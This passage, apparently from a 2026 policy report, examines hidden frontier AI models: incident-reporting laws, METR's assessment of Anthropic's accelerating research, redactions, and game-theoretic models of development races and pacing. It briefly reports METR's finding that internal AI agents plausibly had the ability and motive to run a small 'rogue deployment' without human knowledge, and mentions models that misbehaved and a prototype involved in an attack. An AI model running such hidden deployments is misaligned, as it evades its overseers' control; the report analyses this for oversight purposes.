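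None of these reporting rules requires a developer to warn a foreign government when the developer's model has entered that government's systems. The government that receives a report could pass the warning on, and the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. But a government can share only the incidents it knows about, and California's law does not list foreign governments among those the state may send incident reports to.

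A shorter reporting deadline would also have removed only part of the delay, because the deadline starts only at discovery. OpenAI discovered the June access in August, between 32 and 91 days later. Shortening that period would have required better monitoring of the system.

A company may reasonably want time to work out what happened before it reports. New York's rule allows for this by letting the developer file an early report based on a reasonable belief and amend it later. Australia also needed to know only that the access had happened to protect the portal, not OpenAI's training methods or test scores, so an early warning would have revealed little about OpenAI's trade secrets.

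### Informed officials and an uninformed public

If companies report only in secret, governments may learn about hidden models while the public learns nothing. The California Legislature justified keeping the reports confidential by saying they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Companies may also be more candid in private. For example, METR learned more from Anthropic's private risk report than the public did from the published one.

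Officials can also act on a secret report without publishing it. For example, if an agency had learned of Mythos Preview in February 2026, it could have told hospitals to prepare without naming the model or the company.

Voters cannot judge how officials respond to warnings that voters never see. Confidentiality rules can also keep officials silent even when companies' reports are alarming, and people who know that companies report every three months may mistake that silence for evidence that the hidden models are safe.

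Officials may not be able to do much with a warning. California can fine a company for missing reports, false statements or breaches of its own safety framework, but SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services order a company to stop using a dangerous model. Public pressure might make the company stop, but the public does not know about the danger.

Another serious objection is that officials lack the staff to judge the reports. The Office of Emergency Services mainly prepares California for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. New York and Illinois will charge developers for the cost of running their schemes, which could pay for specialists. But even an expert can do little with a summary that includes no data. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants who have live access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit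 trial plans and results before and during testing.

The bodies with the expertise are largely separate from those with the legal power. CAISI and the UK institute can test models only with the companies' consent, while the state agencies can demand summaries but have no right to test the models. Officials would learn more from giving the agencies access to the institutes' testers, and a right to have them examine internal models, than from extra summaries.

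Some of what officials learn could also reach the public without exposing sensitive details. New York's annual report, starting in 2028, may include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. Illinois will produce a similar report starting in 2029. Officials may use these reports to describe unreleased models in general terms, but are not required to.

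## What outside evaluators found when given access

Officials mostly see a company's own summaries of its unreleased models, but in autumn 2026 METR examined Anthropic's internal data itself. Its assessment, published on 5 November, is the most direct test so far of whether public models give outsiders a misleading picture of a company's progress, because METR could include Anthropic's unreleased models when measuring that progress.

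### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

During its visit from August to October, METR wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from using AI in research, and whether something would soon stop the speed-up from growing.

Anthropic supplied internal benchmark scores, records of how efficiently it had trained past models, figures on computing power and headcount, staff surveys, counts of new code, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed key staff about 15 times. According to METR's summary, which thezvi quotes, the scope of the interviews was wide but fixed beforehand, and it excluded the most sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers met often with METR and collected and analysed data for it. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at the company about measuring the speed-up.

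Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive, but METR still received more than it had expected. METR did not try out the unreleased models and, according to Brinsa, did not ask to. It therefore relied on Anthropic for the models' scores.

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for assessing risks. But according to its *Featured Research* page, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

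### How METR measured the speed-up

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This kind of index uses many models' results on many benchmarks to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability. Software finds the values that together best reproduce the results. This puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale.

METR used these scores to estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a thread of short posts on the forum LessWrong, puts the later trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before.

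The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

Estimates of how fast models improve depend on how difficult the tests are judged to be. Suppose a company's models progress from solving test A to solving test B in one year, and from B to C in the next. If C is as much harder than B as B is than A, progress was steady. If the gap between B and C is twice as large, the rate of progress doubled. The models' results are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires knowing how hard C is. Few models can solve the hardest tests, which leaves little data for estimating how difficult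 those tests are.

METR also drew on evidence besides the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Some of the team disagreed with the conclusion. It applies to "well-specified tasks", which a computer or a language model can grade. METR was less sure about work where success is hard to define.

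### How much the unreleased models mattered

METR based its estimate on a chart that included Anthropic's unreleased model from 2022 and the three recent ones, Models 2, 3 and 4. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the three recent models as better than any the public had seen.

The newest of them raised the estimate only from 1.7, Anthropic's earlier figure, to 1.9. If the earlier rate was 15 points a year, an outsider using Anthropic's figure would expect a gain of about 26 points over the next year, compared with about 29 using METR's. That difference is five or six weeks of progress at the new rate. Public models therefore gave a fairly accurate picture of how fast Anthropic was improving, at least over this period.

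They were less informative about whether the faster pace would last, because it could still have been a single jump at Mythos Preview. Brinsa reports that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible to METR.

The chart also shows roughly how far ahead some of the hidden models were. Dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate. He takes each pair to be versions of one pretrained model. If he is right, the long wait for Model 2 mattered little, because the public model from the same date was nearly as good. But the figures are one reader's measurements from a chart, and if the dates are when staff received the models, customers got the public version later than its date suggests.

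Many outsiders had underestimated the speed-up by much more than 0.2. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

Some of the evidence was public. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread still growing when METR's findings appeared, points out that Anthropic's models show the same change of pace on Epoch AI's index, which includes no internal models. Outsiders who missed the change had the data but did not notice or believe what it implied. Access to the hidden models corrected their view partly because METR's assessment made them look at the trend again.

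### Jump, catch-up or feedback

METR confidently ruled out one explanation, that Anthropic had started to increase its training compute faster. It thought factors other than AI had played a large role in late 2025. By October 2026, it subjectively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the increase in pace. If AI is the cause, better models could speed up work on their successors, and the pace could keep rising.

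Nostalgebraist suggests a less dramatic explanation, which is that Anthropic may have been late to large-scale training for reasoning. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around when companies introduced reasoning models, and continued at that rate. Anthropic's did the same about a year later. The industry's best score has not sped up twice, as it would have if a new cause had added to the old one.

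This reading is closer to METR's than it seems, because METR accepts that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger. The two views differ on what should happen next, since a delayed change in training methods would produce one steady new rate, while feedback from AI research should make the rate rise again. Another year of scores may be enough to tell them apart, but METR's other evidence about the cause is mostly secret.

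Dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. As the table shows, the scores fit well with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a smaller change in the rate of progress.

| Estimate | Later rate as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's, before the newest unreleased models | About 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's analysis with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
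| dprkay's fit with a leap at Mythos Preview | About 1.6 after the leap |
| dprkay's fit with the change ten weeks after an early Mythos Preview | About 1.7 |
| METR's judgement from all its evidence | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.6 times the old rate, Anthropic's models would gain about 24 points over the next year, five fewer than on METR's main estimate. Dprkay thinks the speed-up was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently, but he says the apparent pattern may be noise because the error bars are large.

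*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which analysed Mythos Preview, suggested that the leap could be temporary if it came from extra computing power. It also suggested that Anthropic might optimise its models for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores compared with Epoch AI's. METR's finding about training compute seems to rule out computing power as the cause. But dprkay thinks the finding may concern only the change in slope, in which case computing power could still explain the leap.

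Staff estimates were far higher than any of these. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the poll result as very loose evidence.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined an earlier claim of this kind in April. Taken literally, a fourfold gain would mean that the company would do equally well without AI if every technical employee worked four hours for each hour they work now. The writer thought this very unlikely.

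Even when sincere, such reports can be weak evidence of the company's overall pace. If AI makes half of a project 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54% of the original time, which makes it only 1.8 times faster. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try many more ideas. Each experiment may still have to wait for a training run, and many will fail.

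It is also uncertain how much a higher index matters outside tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks. In the data he cites on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI, models complete much shorter tasks than benchmark trends predict. The length of real work tasks that models could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than those trends implied. Naam could not check this for Anthropic, which had not released comparable data. METR acknowledges the problem but also says that growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of its text.

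### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could tell readers whether its findings depended on the removed material, which they did.

The redacted material includes the detailed description of the data METR saw and the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or of computing power for experiments. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the speed-up. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but says some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what they hide.

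Dprkay quotes an Anthropic researcher, whom METR calls L, as favouring an explanation that has nothing to do with AI, but Anthropic redacted the name of the factor. Readers therefore cannot compare L's explanation with nostalgebraist's or judge whether METR was right to give AI most of the credit.

In the statement that ETV Bharat published, McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called the decision a trade-off that the company was still weighing, and said the information was also commercially sensitive. A company that cared only about its lead over competitors would remove much the same passages, so outsiders cannot tell from the redactions which reason mattered more.

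METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning. It said the public has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also warned that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Readers therefore have to trust both METR's honesty and its interpretation of ambiguous data, on which experts who had seen everything disagreed.

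### On which side of two

The exact size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic has made promises that depend on it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Rodriguez explains that by the time Anthropic reaches this threshold, it plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development.

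Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold as two conditions. Capabilities must be advancing, or about to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automated research is the cause, rather than extra computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic put the speed-up below two in the public version of its August Risk Report but acknowledged in the private version that it might be higher. Benzinga (2026) reported that even publicly the company had lowered its confidence, because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further gains. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

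Both descriptions were true, but they would lead a reader to different guesses about the threshold. If the best estimate is 1.95 and the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure exceeds two is about 43%. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which would reduce that chance somewhat. A reader who learned only that the figure was below two could easily have assumed the company had months to prepare.

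Anthropic came closer to the private wording in early November, when it told investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic had already met it. She based her view on public evidence, since she took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

Her conclusion depends on the choice of baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but she describes the threshold as referring to the fastest earlier rate that lasted. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate was 18 points a year instead of 15, its current rate of 29 would be only 1.6 times as fast. The question is open partly because outsiders cannot see the internal data that would show which earlier rate to use.

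### Evaluations with other terms

METR's earlier work with Anthropic shows how a public release can help even an evaluator with inside access. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe through such research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The staff survey behind it had too few participants and imprecise questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

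METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in it. It agreed because, after Opus 4.6 went on sale, METR's own tests indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody publicly reported that it had. A withheld model doesn't offer this reassurance, because only its developer's staff use it, and they may not publish what they find.

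METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave unpublished tests, monitoring and survey results out of its report, although the report relied heavily on them. METR had seen some of this material in other projects. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which describes the redactions and finds the evidence generally clear. Readers of a favourable review need to know whether the evaluator had agreed to assess what the company left out.

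METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also gave METR unpublished information, such as how staff used the models. METR studied whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

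METR's in-depth study of several companies allowed it to put an upper limit on the danger without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. Tests of public models cannot provide such a limit. But the limit applied to the models of February and March, and METR expected rogue deployments to become harder to stop within months. METR now favours assessing each company at regular intervals over assessing each model when it goes on sale. Regular assessments would also cover models that never go on sale.

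Under a third arrangement, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills and published results while ordinary customers still could not use the model. The public could therefore compare Anthropic's claims with the findings of a government body that had run the model itself. This kind of publication suits a narrow question, because an evaluator can report how often a model completes a simulated attack without explaining how its developer trained it. The developer then has less reason to redact. At Anthropic, METR investigated why progress had sped up, and a full answer would have described the company's methods.

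### Where access falls short

In all these cases the evaluators needed the company's consent. Anthropic invited METR, could decline its requests and supplied the staff who explained the data. METR's broad access makes it less likely that the company showed only favorable evidence, but an evaluator cannot easily notice evidence that nobody mentions. Companies that refuse such access also don't get a report written about them. Outsiders now know much more about the pace of research at Anthropic than at its rivals, so Anthropic may look unusual only because it is better documented.

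Anthropic had conflicting interests when METR published. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and news of rapid progress might attract investors, but the same news brought it closer to a threshold at which it had promised to do more about security. METR needs companies to invite it back, yet it has criticised Anthropic's evidence in public.

Time is another limit. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detailed information, and METR says it is not confident in its final view. A shorter or longer visit might have led to a different conclusion. The models also changed during the work. At a rate of 29 points a year, Anthropic's best model would have gained about 6 points in that time.

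Finally, no other team can repeat the assessment. When Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models for METR two weeks later, they published appendices on how they estimated task difficulty and checked their time horizons. Other researchers can buy access to those models and look for mistakes. dprkay could refit the published chart from the Anthropic assessment, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can examine the evidence that persuaded METR. Thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the full version. McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, which would add detail but come from the company METR was assessing.

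## Whether hidden progress slows or speeds races between developers

When METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, the company's rivals learned this along with the public. A rival with such news might give up, work faster, or cut safety testing to keep up. Without it, the rival has to guess how fast its competitor is improving. Theorists disagree about whether knowing or guessing is more dangerous, mainly because they make different assumptions about what determines who wins a race.

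### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

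A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the rival. At an enmity of 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Since a team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The simplest case has two teams with an enmity of 1.

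If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose the same safety level *s*. If one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s*, so the expected gain is *s*ε/μ. But the team already had a one-half chance of winning, and in that case its lower safety makes a disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/2. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/2. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%.

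If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/2. A weak team will probably lose anyway, so it risks little by skimping on safety, while a strong team can take precautions and still have a good chance of winning. The stronger team wins. With μ = 1, its capability averages 2/3 and its safety level 1/3, so the chance of disaster is 67%.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead. This lowers its score to the highest score the other team could reach by dropping every precaution. With μ = 1, the lead averages 1/3, and the chance of disaster is again 67%.

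The table gives the chance of disaster for other values, worked out from the same paper's formulas for two teams.

| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Two examples with μ = 2 and an enmity of 1 show how learning a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk of disaster. If the teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8 and know only their own, the stronger team thinks it is probably well ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.95. If it learns how close the other team is, it cuts its safety level to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 90%. But if the capabilities are 1.0 and 0.1, learning the other team's capability reassures the stronger team, and the chance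 of disaster falls from 50% to 10%.

Sharing information about capability does more harm than good when skill matters a great deal. If teams know only their own capability, a reckless winner is likely only when both teams are weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ². If they also know each other's capability, the danger arises when two teams are close, and the chance of that falls only as 1/μ. When both enmity and μ are low, sharing information makes the race safer, as the fourth row shows.

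The percentages mean little because nobody knows the values of μ or *e* for real AI companies. Secrecy cannot create the conditions in the safest column, because a company that hides its model from rivals still knows how good it is. The realistic choice is therefore between the last two columns. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were effectively ignorant even of their own position, because they did not know how hard the problem was. That is less true of companies that now measure every new model against the last.

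### How much a small lead decides

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a similar model of two states. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))), where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the race's *decisiveness*. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 88% if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the highest score always wins.

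In an example with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is below 6, and more dangerous when it is above 6. When *m* is close to zero, neither state takes any risk, because cutting corners barely improves its chances of winning. When *m* is high, public knowledge is worse only if enmity is high and capabilities vary enough.

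The reason is clearest for two states that know they are exactly equal. If a state gives up a little safety, ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4, and its expected loss is again ε/2. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity (*e*) of 0.9, both states choose full safety if *m* is 2, but only 0.37 if *m* is 6 and 0.11 if it is 20. Public knowledge therefore makes a close race very dangerous only when a small lead is likely to decide it. With private knowledge, safety rises more slowly as *m* falls, because a weak state that does not know its rival's position still has a reason to gamble.

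It remains unclear how decisive a lead in the AI race is. When OpenAI's public GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks after sixteen days, Anthropic lost part of its lead but stayed in business, which suggests that leads have not been very decisive so far. A lead would decide much more if the leader's model could rapidly build a better successor. A company that expects a small lead to settle everything has a reason to cut back on safety, even if it is wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about fast, certain progress can therefore make a race more dangerous.

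In both basic models only the winner can cause a disaster, but OpenAI's research prototype took part in the attack on Hugging Face without winning any race or reaching a customer. Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which the loser's precautions affect the risk. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it takes less care. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 1 and both contribute equally to the risk, each chooses half the safety level it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless that original level was capped at the maximum of 1.

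Their historical examples come from rivalries between states, and they acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify. They also assume that both sides know how decisive the race is and cannot choose what to reveal. Real developers choose when to publish, and may do so mainly when they expect the news to discourage rivals.

### Openness about methods and capabilities

The race models treat information as knowledge of a rival's position, but a developer that learns how a rival's AI model works can also catch up. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) considers several forms of openness separately. If developers publish their algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them can then work close to the frontier, and any lead is smaller.

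A small lead may not leave enough time for safety work. In Bostrom's example, a developer has a working AI but needs six more months to design, build and test a way to control it. If rivals are close behind, the developer loses its lead by waiting, or by using a safe version that runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. A developer that keeps its methods secret preserves a lead it could use for safety work, though nothing forces it to.

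Bostrom thinks openness about capabilities helps governments and the public to prepare and to oversee developers, but may also intensify the race. He sees openness about safety techniques as clearly good, provided it does not reveal too much else. He also generally welcomes openness about a developer's goals, because rivals who expect to benefit from that developer's success have less reason to rush.

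A developer also has to know that it has a lead before it can use that lead to slow down. Suppose its best internal model is nine months ahead of its rival's public one, and it wants to pause for six months. If the rival has a hidden model four months ahead of its public one, the real lead is only five months, and the developer would fall behind during the pause. A developer that knows hidden models exist, but not how good they are, may refuse to pause even when its lead is long enough. The leader therefore gains room to slow down by hiding its own methods, but loses some of it when rivals hide their models.

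Figures on internal use may be more provocative than test scores for existing models, because they can suggest that a company expects to move faster. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that if a company reveals a large shift of computing power towards internal work, competitors may feel compelled to speed up their own automated research.

### When both would rather hold back

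In these models each team wants to finish first. If developers would prefer to slow down together, they instead face what game theorists call an *assurance game*. The table gives one developer's payoffs in an invented example, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

Each developer gets 4 if both hold back, which is the best outcome for each, but a developer that holds back alone gets nothing. A developer that races gets 3 if the rival holds back and 2 if the rival also races. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better only if *p* is above 2/3. Two developers that each put the probability at 60% will both race, although each would do better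 if both held back.

Hidden models make it harder for a developer to become confident enough that its rival is holding back to do the same. Suppose the developer starts out 60% confident of this and looks for signs that the rival is racing. If a racing rival would show a sign 90% of the time, and one that is holding back never would, finding no sign raises the developer's confidence to 94%, and it holds back. If a racing rival can hide its work well enough to show a sign only 20% of the time, finding none raises that confidence only to 65%, just short of the threshold for holding back.

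False alarms can also end cooperation. Suppose the developer starts with *p* at 80% and hears a rumour that its rival has a powerful hidden model. If such rumours surround 90% of companies that are racing and 30% of those that are not, *p* falls to 57%. The developer then starts to race, perhaps against a rival that had been holding back. Both companies would benefit if the rival could show that it had no hidden model, but a denial is hard to believe, as with the GPT-5 rumour.

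Each developer must also believe that the other trusts it. A developer that expects its rival to doubt its restraint will expect the rival to race, and so will race too. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, addresses this problem. The signatories describe intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. One of them, John Schulman, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate.

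Visibility can also lower the threshold. If a developer can quickly see that its rival has broken a pause, it can resume work before losing much. Suppose this raises the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1. Holding back is then worth 3*p* + 1, which beats racing whenever *p* is above one half.

This depends on the payoffs. If a lone racer got 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and more information alone would not make anyone stop. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026) describes a preprint that distinguishes these situations. In the "Trust" case, both sides prefer to pause but fear exploitation, as in the assurance game. In "Preemption", both race, and in "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard races. A larger advantage for the winner makes agreement harder.

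It is uncertain which case describes the AI companies. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Dario Amodei's September call for a slower pace, which would fit the "Trust" case. But expressing support commits them to little. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made the call. A leader benefits if everyone keeps their current position, so rivals may learn less from a leader's call to slow down than from one by a company that was behind.

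### Why pacing proposals need visible progress

Amodei wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he blames commercial incentives for a race to the bottom and says Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. This can work only if customers and rivals can see which company is safer.

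The Anthropic CEO's first step is to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, they would examine models during training, report incidents and check whether a company follows its safety practices. Anthropic said it would grant this access without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The later steps are limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, then wider international coordination. Another Outlook India article, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, says the common aim is to make pacing verifiable, so that it does not depend on each company's restraint.

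In November, Amodei added principles for legislation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, lists five in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), including embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement.

A speed limit on AI progress does not work if it applies only to public models. Suppose companies agree to improve by no more than 15 ECI points a year. A company could release models at that rate while its internal models improved by 29 points a year, the recent trend at Anthropic. After a year, the gap between its internal and public models would have grown by 14 points, but the company would appear to outsiders to have complied. Outlook India reports that Elon Musk, responding to Amodei's essay, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them might reduce misuse,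 but the companies would still be racing, and each would know less about the others.

When OpenAI published its perplexity figures, Pachocki called for developers to agree on a first limit, "measured by some key metric we can track across labs", and to say what they must achieve before they cross it. He also wants them to agree on how to test the models by the time anyone first uses them, which is usually well before release.

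International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Perplexity also does not reflect later training, so a company could stop at the limit and keep making its model more capable. Rivals cannot measure a withheld model's perplexity because they cannot run it. Amodei's embedded evaluators could measure every company's internal models on the same text, if all the companies admitted them.

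An earlier scheme similarly depended on disclosure. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers coordinate pauses when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. If a developer withholds the model, others can join the pause only if that developer tells them about the failure. It may prefer to say nothing if it fears its rivals will use the pause to catch up.

Some bargains also require rivals to know the size of the gap. *The IAEA Solution* examines bargains in which a leader shares some technical discoveries and a laggard agrees not to pursue a risky technology. When the rewards of leadership are high, such a bargain can prevent a race only for some sizes of gap. Companies that misjudge the gap may miss a bargain that would have worked, or agree to one that soon collapses.

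The New Indian Express doubts that anyone can verify a limit on self-improvement from outside. The 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. A data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. This is a strong objection to relying on satellites or public benchmarks, but a weaker one to relying on evaluators who can read a company's training records. Those evaluators would still have to find out whether the records were complete.

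Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it really postponed its next pretraining run. According to thezvi, its share-sale filing says that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Lawyers write such filings to protect a company from lawsuits, so this does not prove that Anthropic was insincere. But the filing would give rivals little reason to become more confident that Anthropic was slowing down.

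### What rivals did after announcements

Before 2026, the best-studied announcement was GPT-3's. Cottier estimates that it sped up rivals by six months, but this estimate is very uncertain and does not isolate the effect of knowing that such a model was possible.

OpenAI did not visibly slow down after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. It released GPT-5.5 to the public sixteen days later, while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos Preview. Sixteen days is too short to develop a model in response, so OpenAI seems mostly to have followed its existing plans. It may have shortened the last round of testing or brought the launch forward, but only its internal schedule could show that.

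OpenAI's next step looked more cautious. In mid-2026 it offered GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group first, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. OpenAI may have been copying Anthropic, but it may also have been worried about the model's hacking skills or the government's reaction. A company can release a model more cautiously without developing the next one more slowly.

In the autumn, OpenAI paused some training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, mainly because its own models had misbehaved. Amodei had published an essay calling for a slowdown shortly before, but Altman said that OpenAI had already been discussing the subject for weeks, so the essay may have reflected a change of mood more than it caused one. By November OpenAI was releasing new models again.

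Some disclosures were followed by others. Seventeen days after METR published its findings on Anthropic, OpenAI released its perplexity figures, which Hindustan Times describes as data that companies usually guard as trade secrets. Microsoft then published a comparable figure for its own model. Anthropic did not immediately follow. Thezvi suggests that securities law may have prevented the company from doing so, because it was in a quiet period until 14 December after its share sale. He and Ajeya Cotra of METR called on other developers to publish their figures. None of this shows that OpenAI was responding to METR, or that the new figures led any company to change its training plans.

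We cannot tell from these cases whether announcements speed up races, because nobody knows what the rivals would otherwise have done. Training a frontier model takes months, so a rival that releases one soon after an announcement usually made the key decisions beforehand. If the rival responds slowly, the announcement's effect is hard to separate from the effects of new chips, new investors and better AI research tools. METR dates the faster progress at Anthropic to October 2025, six months before the Mythos announcement, so the announcement cannot have started it.

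Companies also choose when to announce models. If a developer announces a model because it suspects a rival is about to release a similar one, the rival's release will soon follow even if the announcement had no effect. The March leak of Mythos would make a better test, since Anthropic did not choose its timing. Researchers could compare how rivals divided their staff and computing power in the weeks before and after the leak. But those records are private, and any response may have gone into models that are still unreleased.

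### When concealment dampens a race

The theories and the few real cases suggest that the effect of concealment depends mainly on the following conditions.

| Condition | Concealment tends to dampen the race if | Concealment tends to inflame it if |
|---|---|---|
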